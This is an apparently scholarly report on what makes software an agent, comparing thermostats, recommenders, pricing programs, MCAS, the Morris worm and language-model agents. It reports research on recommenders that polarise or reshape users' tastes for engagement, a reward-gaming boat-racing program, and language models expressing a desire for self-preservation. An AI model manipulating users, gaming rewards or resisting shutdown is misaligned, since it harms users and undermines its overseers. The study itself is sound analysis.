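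The program learns from records of what earlier versions and other recommenders showed, which biases it. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old policy showed the worst item most often and the best item least often. Without a correction, a program that learns from these records recommends each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It would pick the best item less than 5% of the time and the two middling items about 14% each. Multiplying each record's influence by *π*/*β* corrects the bias, where *π* is the new policy's probability of showing the item and *β* is the old policy's. With this correction, the program learned to pick the best item.

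Chen and colleagues also tested their changes on YouTube users. The correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most heavily recommended videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, but their total viewing time did not change significantly. A further correction, which accounts for a page showing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains cannot simply be added together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

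None of these tests measured the benefit of counting the later hours, because the old and new versions in each test used the same reward. The 0.85% therefore comes from a better way of learning.

### A worked example with two videos

Suppose a recommender shows a new user five videos, one at a time, and each can be about either football or chess. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each football video. They have a 30% chance of clicking on the first chess video, but seeing it makes them curious, which raises the chance to 70% for later chess videos.

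| What the program shows each time | Expected clicks, first time | Expected clicks, next four times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Chess | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Chess, if the user's taste could not change | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A program that counts only the present click recommends football, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A program that counts all five clicks recommends chess, giving up 0.2 of a click at the start to gain 0.8 later. Its advantage comes entirely from changing the user, as the last row shows.

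How far ahead a program must look depends on the numbers. If the sequence has no end and each later click counts for *δ* times as much as the one before, football is worth 0.5 / (1 − *δ*) and chess is worth (0.3 + 0.4*δ*) / (1 − *δ*), so chess is better when *δ* is above 0.5.

The program can change users' tastes using only records in which people who saw chess early went on to click more. It has no instruction to change tastes and may not represent them separately. The change is not necessarily bad for users, who may be glad to have discovered chess.

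### The case for calling recommenders agents

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, argue that recommenders make decisions fully enough to count as agents. Their definition covers any program that people can describe as having a model of its environment, if it uses the model to act toward its goals and gathers information to update it. A recommender's environment includes the user. The program picks an item, the user clicks on it or leaves, and that response determines the program's reward and informs its next pick.

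They express this in the standard terms of decision theory. The expected utility of an action *a* in state *s* is

*EU*(*a*, *s*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *a*, *s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*′)

Here *P* is the probability that the action will lead to state *s*′, *U* is the value of that outcome, and the sum covers every possible outcome. *P* corresponds to the program's beliefs about the user and *U* to its goal. The program need not compute this sum. Burr and colleagues also accept rules of thumb that training has tuned to give good results, just as they accept that people rely on rules of thumb.

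Because the program's reward depends on what the user does, it benefits from influencing the user. Burr and colleagues distinguish several ways to do this. *Coercion* takes away options, as when a site makes people sit through an advertisement. *Deception* misrepresents options, as clickbait does. *Trading* offers something that benefits both sides, such as a relevant article in return for a click. *Nudging* exploits people's predictable biases without lying to them. Over a longer period, the interaction may also change what users believe or find rewarding, which are the user's own *P* and *U* in the formula.

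The classification is useful, but some of its categories are better evidence of agency than others. A programmer can make an advertisement unskippable with a fixed rule and no model of the user, and the person who writes a misleading headline is usually the one deceiving readers. A recommender contributes more to trading and nudging, because it has to learn which items work on which people. However, it may not be able to distinguish trading from nudging because, as Burr and colleagues note, a click shows that an item was rewarding enough to click on, but not why.

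Their phrase "can be described" is almost as broad as Russell and Norvig's definition, but the requirement to keep learning makes the definition as a whole much narrower. A pocket calculator doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a recommender that has stopped training.

### Crook's agential profile

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates a YouTube-like recommender on eight properties drawn from philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI research, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer on whether it is an agent.

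| Property | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High | Training fits all its choices to one measurable objective |
| Structural coherence | High | Engineers train all the parts of the network together |
| Flexibility | Moderate to high | It suits its choices to each user, but cannot invent new kinds of action |
| Learning | Fairly high | It copes with sparse data, but cannot transfer what it learns to other tasks |
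| Autonomy, meaning starting actions unprompted | Low to moderate | It runs unsupervised, but only responds to users |
| Temporal coherence | Low to moderate | It can carry out a sequence of actions, but has no lasting memory or identity |
| Reflexivity | Very low | It cannot reflect on its goals or reasons |
| Embodiment | Very low | It has no body to move or maintain |

These ratings are rough estimates, as Crook says, and the low ones for working memory and autonomy depend on the design. Crook writes that the system has no working memory, but the program that Chen and colleagues describe carries a summary of the user's history from one video to the next. That is a kind of memory, although it covers the user's past rather than the program's own. A recommender that also decided when to send phone notifications would have more autonomy, because it would start many of its interactions itself.

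A recommender can rate low on autonomy in Crook's sense and still rate high on directness of impact, one of the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues. The program waits for a user to open the page, but it then shows recommendations without an employee approving each one.

### Agency that people fail to notice

Crook thinks recommenders are risky partly because they have the properties that make an agent hard to deal with but few of the ones that would put people on their guard. According to the psychological research Crook draws on, people recognise agents automatically from signs such as a body, movement that starts by itself, visible pursuit of a goal, and persistence over time. A runner who meets a growling dog, for example, recognises an agent with conflicting goals and changes route. Other properties, such as fast learning and flexible behaviour, make an agent hard to deal with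 but are not visible. Animals and people, unlike recommenders, tend to have both sets of properties.

The argument applies when a system is *adversarial* toward a person. Crook calls a system adversarial when it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on the person acting against their own considered goals, such as going to bed on time, even if nobody designed it to do so. Crook sets four conditions for blaming a harm on the system's whole profile, and argues that compulsive use of video and social media plausibly meets them.

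1. *The person suffers harm by acting against their considered goals.* Many users report spending more time on these services than they would like.
2. *The system behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on this.* Companies that sell advertising profit from users' time, and their recommenders behave accordingly.
3. *The harm depends on the system's agent-like abilities.* Crook cites a finding that the use of recommenders increases excessive viewing.
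4. *The harm depends on the person's failure to recognise the system as an agent.* People respond differently to the same system depending on how someone describes it to them.

The first condition is the easiest to accept. The second holds only some of the time, because a person who planned to watch for an hour and does so adds to the company's viewing time without acting against any goal. The evidence for the third does not establish how much the program's learning matters, since an endless supply of free videos might keep people watching even with a much cruder program.

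Crook admits that the fourth condition is the most contentious and that the evidence is only suggestive. It is also open to doubt because many people already say "the algorithm" tries to keep them watching, yet they carry on watching. Perhaps this is not the automatic recognition that Crook has in mind, which would make a runner slow down before thinking about it. An experiment could help settle this by showing a random half of users a clear sign that a program is choosing videos to hold their attention, then checking whether they stop sooner than the others. Crook suggests that the law could require such signs if research showed that they worked.

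### Incentives in short-sighted learners

If counting later clicks causes the trouble, an obvious precaution is to count only the current click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this works, using simple simulations with no real users.

They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the program's score, *revealed* if the program would tend to learn that behaviour given enough training and capacity, and *pursued* if the program does it. In the chess example, the incentive to change the user's taste is present for both programs, because doing so would bring both of them more clicks over time. It is hidden for the program that counts only the current click, because that program should never learn to act on it.

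In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move, so its reward depends on both its last move and its current one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round. But a program that always defects gets −0.5 each round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is like showing chess, since it lowers the reward now and raises it in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set their programs to maximize only the current round's reward, so a program passes the test if it defects.

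Ordinary learning programs passed almost every time. The results changed when the researchers added an outer loop, a second layer of training that ran many learners and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still learned only from its current reward, but in large groups the survivors often cooperated because the outer loop had selected programs that did well over time.

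A short-sighted Q-learning program failed even without an outer loop, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The program mostly repeated its last move, so it largely experienced cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. This could make cooperating look about as good as defecting, even though defecting was better in every round.

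Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. Adding the outer loop made its predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. Some change also happened without the outer loop, because the researchers had built it into the simulation. They also tried moving the learners between separate copies of the simulated world, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused. This largely fixed the problem in the game but did not work well on the news site.

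Something like an outer loop exists outside simulations. Chen and colleagues ran each new version of YouTube's recommender for several days and moved successful versions into regular use. This kind of selection could favour a version that happened to change people's tastes in a way that raised viewing time after three days, even though the program's reward covered only a few hours. Krueger and colleagues did not study company trials, and a trial of a few days would pick up only fast changes. Still, the process of building and selecting recommenders can favour effects that appear after the horizon in a program's reward.

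### Polarising simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a program that counts later clicks. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender changes people's opinions to increase engagement.

Two students, Alice and Bob, might click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The program's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. What users do next therefore depends on opinions and interests that the program cannot observe, and these may depend on what it showed them before. The program can thus earn a reward either by showing something the user already likes or by showing something that changes the user in a way that leads to clicks later.

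Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. This definition is very close to the adaptation test, with the training process counted as part of the system. Showing chess in the two-video example also meets the definition, because the program would have learned to show football without the change in taste.

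Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five kinds of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. A Q-learning program recommended 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. At first, the strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Following research on social media, the simulation had partisan users become more partisan when they saw posts from the opposing side, up to a ceiling of 75%.

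The program learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-wing user, it inferred the user's views during about the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half it showed left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist posts to centrists, whom it could not polarise. The pattern also appeared with four kinds of user that were absent from its training.

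A rough calculation shows why this can increase total clicks. Each right-wing post shown to the strongly left-wing user loses 0.3 of a click, so eight of them lose 2.4. If they raised the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to the 75% ceiling, the last 15 recommendations would bring in 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra clicks.

Yet a much simpler program, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the best source, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a designer could sometimes rule out tampering with little loss of performance. Both conclusions depend on a simulation that the researchers designed so that users could be polarised. The experiment therefore shows that a program can find and use such an opportunity,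 but not how often one arises with real users.

Their definition of tampering also covers harmless cases, because it identifies programs that use their influence on users more reliably than programs that misuse it. A recommender of piano lessons, for example, might show easy pieces first because learning them helps beginners enjoy harder ones later. This counts as tampering because training would have produced a different policy without that effect on the learner.

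### Measuring the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to predict such changes before a company releases a recommender. They also used a simulation, in which each user's taste was a direction on a circle and all users began near 130°. Users whose tastes were near either of two other directions chose more predictably, so they were easier to keep engaged. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole sequence.

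The long-run recommender drove users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted one moved them in the same direction, but much less. Carroll and colleagues judged these shifts by asking how much users would have valued their choices if their tastes had stayed as they were at the start, or had drifted as they would under random recommendations. They then trained a third recommender that was also rewarded for doing well on these two measures.

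| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with the added measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender did best on engagement and worst on both other measures. Judged by the tastes its users started with, what they ended up choosing had no value to them. The third program largely avoided this problem. Carroll and colleagues describe its loss of engagement as slight, but the loss was about 30% and left it below even the short-sighted program, so a company paid by advertisers might hesitate to use it.

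A real company cannot directly observe its users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to infer them from past choices, and ranking the recommenders by the inferred tastes gave the same order as ranking them by the true tastes. They warn that real people are more complicated than their simulated users, and that they designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to change people. In 2022 they wrote that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence by real recommenders "has yet to be measured".

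### Effects on real users

Experiments on real platforms show that which posts or videos people are shown affects them. Burr and colleagues discuss one by Kramer and colleagues, who reported in 2014 that they had influenced Facebook users' emotions by varying the content they showed them. Chen and colleagues' tests on YouTube measured an effect on behaviour, with users spending more time watching.

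Neither result shows that a recommender was trying to change anyone. In the Facebook experiment, the researchers chose which kinds of content to vary. A fixed filter with no goal could have made the same changes, with the same effect on users' moods. The YouTube tests measured how much people watched, not whether their tastes had changed.

A program can benefit from a change in taste without pursuing it. Suppose the recommender that counts only the present click shows the new user a chess video once, by chance. The user becomes curious, the program's estimate for chess rises from 30% to 70%, and it shows chess from then on. The user ends up with the same new interest and makes the same clicks afterward as under the program that looked ahead. Someone who compared the two users at the end of the week could not tell which program each had used.

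Only the program that looks ahead would choose a first video with a lower chance of a click because of its effect on the user. Evidence of pursuit therefore has to come from something like the adaptation test, which researchers can run in a simulation by switching off the link between recommendations and tastes. Nobody can switch off that link on a real platform, but a company could train two versions on the same records, one counting only the immediate click and the other counting clicks over several weeks. If the second version repeatedly recommended items that were less likely to be clicked but later changed people's tastes, that would be fairly good evidence of pursuit, though the company would still have to rule out other benefits of those items, such as introducing people to a long series.

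### A recommender that keeps training

A recommender easily meets Franklin and Graesser's conditions, because it runs continuously and its choices affect the clicks it receives next. If it takes later rewards into account, it also has all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics to a large degree. Engineers specify viewing time as the goal and leave the choice among millions of videos to training. A recommender that only predicts clicks is just as goal-directed but does not plan.

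The adaptation test is harder to apply, because the answer depends on whether retraining is part of the system. Chen and colleagues trained their YouTube program continuously, with new records reaching it in under 24 hours. Suppose videos of one type used to lead to a long evening of viewing, but people now get bored after one and leave. The network running at that moment keeps recommending them. By the next day, the new records contain smaller rewards after these videos, and training makes the network less likely to recommend them.

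It makes sense to count the training software as part of the system, because it runs for as long as the recommender does and learns from the effects of the recommender's choices. Leaving it out would be like judging whether a mouse can learn by looking at a single moment of its behaviour. The engineers choose the reward, the time horizon and which versions to keep, but they are outside the system, like the thermostat's designers.

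Looking ahead and continuing to learn are separate properties. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that works toward a total over many steps but trains only on records that another policy produced, without contact with users. If a company trained such a program once and then froze it, the program would follow a far-sighted policy that never changed. The two-video example shows how combinations of the two properties differ. Suppose that chess recommendations suddenly stop making new users curious, so that their click rate on chess stays at 30%.

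| What the program counts | Frozen after training | Retrained on new records |
|---|---|---|
| The present click | Keeps showing football | Keeps showing football |
| All five clicks | Keeps showing chess and loses clicks | Goes back to football |

Only the program in the lower right changes its policy because its effect on people's tastes has changed. The short-sighted program that retrains would still switch to chess if new users began clicking on chess more than half the time. It passes the adaptation test for clicks and fails it for tastes, so it makes sense to call it an agent that pursues clicks but not one that pursues changes in its users.

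Even the program that passes for both has to keep exploring to notice some changes, as the pricing programs do. Chen and colleagues' program explored by picking some of its recommendations at random from a larger set of likely videos. They avoided purely random choices, which could have shown people inappropriate videos.

The horizon is a more serious limit. Suppose some videos keep people watching all evening but leave them so tired of the site that they quit a month later. A program that adds up rewards over 4 to 10 hours would keep recommending these videos, because its total would not include the later loss. The people who quit would also be missing from new records, so each round of training would fit the program more closely to those who stayed.

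## What the seven cases share and where they differ

The table compares the systems on the same tests. Control software has two rows because Remote Agent and MCAS differ so much. The trading row covers the algorithm that made the large sale in 2010, and the worm row covers the Morris worm. The pricing row covers a program that is still learning and exploring, and the recommender row covers one that counts later viewing and retrains every day.

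The second column shows whether each case counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. The next four show this report's own ratings of each case on the characteristics from Chan and colleagues.

| System | Agent by feedback and persistence | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Adaptation test, system alone | Adaptation test, with creation process |
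|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Low | High | High | Low | Fails | Passes |
| RPA robot, unattended | Borderline | Low | High | Low | Low | Fails | Passes |
| Remote Agent | Yes | Medium | High | High | High | Passes for faults in its model | Passes |
| MCAS | Yes | Low | High | Medium | Low | Fails | Passes |
| Selling algorithm | Yes | Low | High | Low | Low | Fails | Passes |
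| Worm | Yes | Low | High | Medium | Low | Fails | Passes |
| Pricing program | Yes | High | High | High | High | Passes | Passes |
| Recommender | Yes | High | High | High | High | Passes | Passes |

### Ratings open to argument

The thermostat rates high on goal-directedness and the selling algorithm rates low, although both work toward a number. The thermostat's owner wants the room at 20°C, but the mutual fund company targeted 9% of the trading volume only as a method of selling, so the 9% counts as an instruction, not a goal. The algorithm would also rate high under a literal reading of the "as if" definition from Chan and colleagues.

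MCAS falls in between. Boeing wanted it to lower the nose at high angles of attack, but MCAS calculated each push without regard to whether the previous one had worked. The worm also falls in between, because it spread well but attracted the attention that Morris reportedly wanted to avoid.

Remote Agent rates only medium for underspecification because its engineers had described every activity and its effects. The pricing program had just 15 prices to choose from, but nobody had described the effects of choosing any of them.

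The high planning ratings in the last two rows are the most generous, because they are based on linked decisions rather than a plan made in advance. A reader who expects such a plan would rate both programs low on planning.

The recommender's directness is debatable too, because the user still decides whether to watch.

### Where the tests disagree

Seven of the eight systems meet Franklin and Graesser's definition, and it is unclear whether the robot does. Five of the eight fail the adaptation test when it is applied to each system alone. The two tests therefore give clearly different results for the thermostat, MCAS, the selling algorithm and the worm, which meet the definition but fail the adaptation test.

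This conflict is smaller than it seems, because Franklin and Graesser wanted the broadest class that still excluded programs like payroll, and they expected others to divide it further. They describe one division that Brustoloni proposed in 1991. *Regulation agents* react to each input and neither plan nor learn, *planning agents* plan, and *adaptive agents* plan and learn. The five systems that fail the adaptation test are all regulation agents. Remote Agent is a planning agent, and the pricing program and the recommender are adaptive agents if linked decisions count as planning.

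Other tests would classify the cases differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition on the one behind the adaptation test, but also requires a system to be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. Remote Agent clearly can. The pricing program stores one expected profit for each price in each situation and nothing about how its rival will respond, so whether it qualifies depends on whether that single number counts as such a representation.

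Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for a condition for agency that doesn't depend on the observer. They sort systems into three classes. Class I systems turn inputs into outputs without memory. Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule. Only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class doesn't guarantee it.

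The pricing program and the recommender would qualify. Although Remote Agent is the most deliberate planner in the table, it probably would not qualify, because it remembered faults but always made plans by the same procedure.

Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are two names for the same device. Class II seems right for a thermostat that switches on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C. At 20°C it may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last, so it has a tiny memory. Neither class can contain agents, so a thermostat is not an agent under this classification either way.

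The boundary between Class II and Class III is a more serious problem. The pricing program belongs in Class II if its table counts as a memory that a fixed learning procedure reads and updates, but in Class III if the table counts as the program's rule. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a chosen frame, because that view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. But their own classes seem to require someone to decide first what counts as a change of rule.

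### Redrawing the boundary

Every system passes the adaptation test if the process that created it counts as part of it, so the last column can't be used to classify the systems. People do all the adapting for the thermostat, the robot, MCAS, the selling algorithm and the worm. For example, Morris added the worm's one-in-seven rule to defeat administrators who might fake an infection.

The recommender and the pricing program would no longer qualify as agents if their learning software were excluded from the system. The verdict on Remote Agent is the most stable, because including its engineers as part of it only extends the range of changes it could handle.

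Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the boundary is hard to see. Everitt and colleagues had proposed making recommenders safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. This would seem to remove the incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if engineers build the model from records of past users, a change in how people react to what they see would change the records, then the model, and then the recommender's policy. The system would then be adapting to its influence on people. It might not be if engineers built the model in some other way, yet the original diagram of the system looks the same in both cases.

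The number of agents can also depend on how closely one looks at a system. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that manages files on a Unix computer. One part wanders through the file system, one compresses files, one makes backups, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each part senses and acts continually, so they count Sumpy as both one agent and a group of agents.

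### Is there one property that agents share?

Most people would probably not call a thermostat an agent, as Kagan and colleagues acknowledge. The word is easier to apply to the pricing program, since the standard textbook on reinforcement learning calls any program that learns this way an agent. NASA used the word in Remote Agent's name, and Burr and colleagues argue for applying it to recommenders. These examples come from specialists, so they don't show how the public uses the word.

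These three systems differ from the other five in three columns: underspecification, long-term planning and the adaptation test for the system alone. Varying the cases shows which of these properties matters most.

- *Adaptation.* If engineers freeze the pricing program, it fails the adaptation test overnight, but few people would stop calling it an agent the next morning. A thermostat that could detect a cooling unit and reverse its own rule would pass that version of the test, yet it would still seem like a thermostat.
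- *Planning.* Google's cooling controller looked only a short time ahead, but it is at least as natural to call it an agent as Remote Agent.
- *Underspecification.* The frozen pricing program and the cooling controller both have a lot of it, and the improved thermostat has little.

Underspecification therefore fits ordinary usage best, but it isn't enough by itself. A satnav needs only a destination and works out the route, yet people think of it as a tool, presumably because the driver does the steering, which means the satnav lacks directness of impact. The table can't show that directness matters, because all eight systems have it. Chan and colleagues seem right that the characteristics indicate agency mainly in combination.

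### Does damage follow agency?

In these cases, damage did not rise with goal-directedness. Remote Agent rates high on goal-directedness and did no harm. MCAS rates lower and contributed to two fatal crashes. The selling algorithm rates lower still and helped set off a market crash.

Directness of impact doesn't explain the differences between the cases either, because a thermostat acts as directly as MCAS but has far less authority. Directness does matter within a single case, since MCAS acted on the aircraft itself while the stick shaker only warned the pilots.

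Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express this idea as a formula:

expected loss = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*]

*P*(*F*) is the chance that the system fails. *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level *A*, and *E*[*S* | *H*] is the average size of the loss when harm occurs. Under their assumptions, *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the chance that a faulty output takes effect. A designer can reduce it without making the system more accurate, by requiring approval, making the system easier to override or detecting faults sooner.

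They illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, taking the loss as $440 million, the middle term as 0.9 and the greatest possible loss as $500 million, and calculate a 0.98 chance of failure. But a probability can't be worked out from a single loss, and 0.9 was their rating of how automated the system was, not a measured chance of harm.

The estimate for better oversight is more plausible. It assumes a five-minute emergency stop and human approval for unusual orders, and gives an expected loss of about $74 million. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, so stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million if losses built up evenly.

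The formula assumes that harm requires a failure. This fits MCAS, Knight's program and the worm. But a pricing program that learns to keep prices high harms customers while doing what its owner wanted, and a recommender that increases viewing time by changing people's tastes hasn't malfunctioned either. Srivastava and Sah could count every harmful output as a failure, but they intend *P*(*F*) to measure accuracy and robustness, and it would no longer do that.

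Goal-directedness may therefore affect the kind of harm more than the amount. Chan and colleagues describe a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It left the course and circled indefinitely, scoring well without finishing the race. A thermostat also pursues its goal reliably, but it can't find an unexpected way to reach it, so this kind of harm seems to require underspecification as well as goal-directedness.

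### What notorious cases can show

MCAS, the selling algorithm and the worm are in the table largely because they are notorious, and choosing cases this way can skew the conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes re-examined three well-known studies in comparative politics that had chosen cases by their outcome. When she tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed each time.

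A list of disasters could badly mislead readers about which kind of system is more dangerous. Suppose companies run a million scripted controllers and a thousand learned ones, and ten of the scripted controllers and one of the learned ones cause disasters. The list would contain ten times as many scripted controllers as learned ones, even though each learned controller was 100 times as likely to cause a disaster.

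Notorious cases can still refute some claims. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development Considerations for Case Selection* points out that researchers should often choose cases by outcome when testing whether a condition is necessary. MCAS refutes the claim that a program has to plan or learn to do great damage. But it can't show how often simple programs do damage, or whether planning would have made MCAS more dangerous.

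The problem remains with a larger collection of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers AI agents, records whether each outcome occurred or was only possible. The middle column below shows its total counts for generative systems that acted. The last column shows figures from its full catalogue, adjusted for how each incident came to light.

| Level of autonomy | Outcome occurred | Share after adjustment |
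|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 42% |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 45% |

The adjustment removes most of the pattern in the middle column, where autonomy seems to make harm much more likely. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed flaws, which rarely involve an actual outcome, compared with only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous records. The adjusted figures aren't reliable either, since some of the groups behind them contain only one or two records, and *The Agent Incident Registry* warns against drawing conclusions from them.

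Some sources also cover one type of harm better than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to things like public information and democratic processes. A researcher who relied on company filings would find many more risks like Knight's than like a recommender's.

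A better approach is to compare similar failures at different levels of autonomy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) does this with 695 incidents, using the low-autonomy ones as a baseline. It examines how the form of each failure changes when the agent does more by itself, and draws no conclusions from the number of incidents at each level. The comparison between MCAS and the stick shaker is similar, though it can't show how often a bad reading leads to disaster because a system acts on it directly.

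## Whether language-model agents differ in degree or in kind

A language-model agent takes its goal in ordinary English, unlike the eight systems compared so far, and can search the web, write a program or send an email to reach that goal. Some researchers think this makes it a new kind of agent, while others think it differs from older systems only in degree. A third group thinks neither the old systems nor the new ones are agents.

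### Agency on a scale

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, and their scheme sets no point at which a new kind of agent begins. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, also gives each system a profile, using five dimensions. Three of them (goal-directedness, direct impact and long-term planning) match Chan and colleagues' dimensions, and the other two are autonomy and acting for reasons. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, recommends thinking about agency in several dimensions rather than looking for one correct definition.

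*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates actual systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without outside direction. *Efficacy* combines how much it can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. *Goal complexity* rises with the number of subgoals a system has to balance and put in order. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can do.

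| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car matches or exceeds the language-model agent in every column except generality, where the agent is level with a chatbot that has no tools. No single column sets language-model agents apart, as one would expect if they differ from the other systems in degree.

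The ratings are judgements about models that are now old. On the efficacy scale, a system with a minor impact on the physical world scores 3, so a thermostat would, oddly, tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and all its tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that this part of the scheme offers only initial guidance. They also call agents built on large general-purpose models a "new class", which is compatible with a scale because a new class can still differ from older systems in degree.

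Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, uses the history of multi-agent systems, the field that studies how agents interact, to argue that language-model agents are continuous with earlier ones. By the mid-1990s, researchers in the field described agents as acting without supervision, responding to change, taking the initiative and dealing with other agents. Botti thinks "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for this work. One of his examples is a smart home that IBM described as agentic AI, in which one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Researchers had already studied such arrangements for decades.

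Botti compares the new agents with the *belief-desire-intention* design of the 1990s. Such an agent keeps a record of what it takes to be true, works out possible goals, and commits to some of them. It keeps each commitment until it succeeds, finds that success is impossible, or has something more important to do. A language-model agent that writes a plan, acts and reads the result does something similar. But Botti concedes that breaking an arbitrary instruction into steps is "a leap in capability" compared with choosing from a fixed library of plans.

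His history shows that the concept of an agent is old, which is a good reason to read the old research. But an old concept can come to cover new kinds of things, as the concept of a vehicle came to cover aircraft, so his history doesn't show that all agents are of one kind.

### The case for a break

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, accept that the new systems share conceptual roots with older agents. They argue that the new systems differ because they can take on open-ended tasks that go beyond their training data, and can reason and communicate in human-like ways. They imagine an assistant that plans a trip to Vietnam, books the flights and hotels, watches the weather forecast, and rearranges the itinerary when a flight is late. They contrast it with a chatbot that only answers questions about flights.

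The assistant contrasts less sharply with NASA's Remote Agent, which also made its own plans and replaced them when equipment seemed to fail. The assistant's main advantage is that it can start work on a task involving Vietnamese hotels without anyone first writing a model of them, as engineers had to do for Remote Agent's spacecraft.

The travel assistant is also hypothetical. Mukherjee and Chang's main real example is OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Their source is OpenAI's own announcement. Such tools exist and work, but a company's description of its product is weak evidence of how independently the product makes decisions.

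### Machines that do not maintain themselves

*Enactivists* are philosophers and cognitive scientists who base their account of agency on how living things maintain themselves. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sets out the three conditions for agency in the most widely used version of this view.

- *Individuality.* The system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the boundary.
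- *Normativity.* What counts as good or bad for the system follows from what it needs in order to go on existing.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system actively regulates its exchanges with the environment.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar is a standard example of an agent, since it will die if it keeps failing to find food. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied the conditions for agency to large language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

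A language-model agent's survival does not depend on its actions in this way. If it books the wrong hotel, the computer running it carries on as before. *Agency from a causal perspective* points out that language models express a desire for self-preservation, while recommenders and satnavs do not, but expressing that desire does not keep a model running. The Morris worm came closer to the enactivists' idea of an agent, because it had to keep copying itself to avoid dying out as computers shut down, though a programmer had given it that aim.

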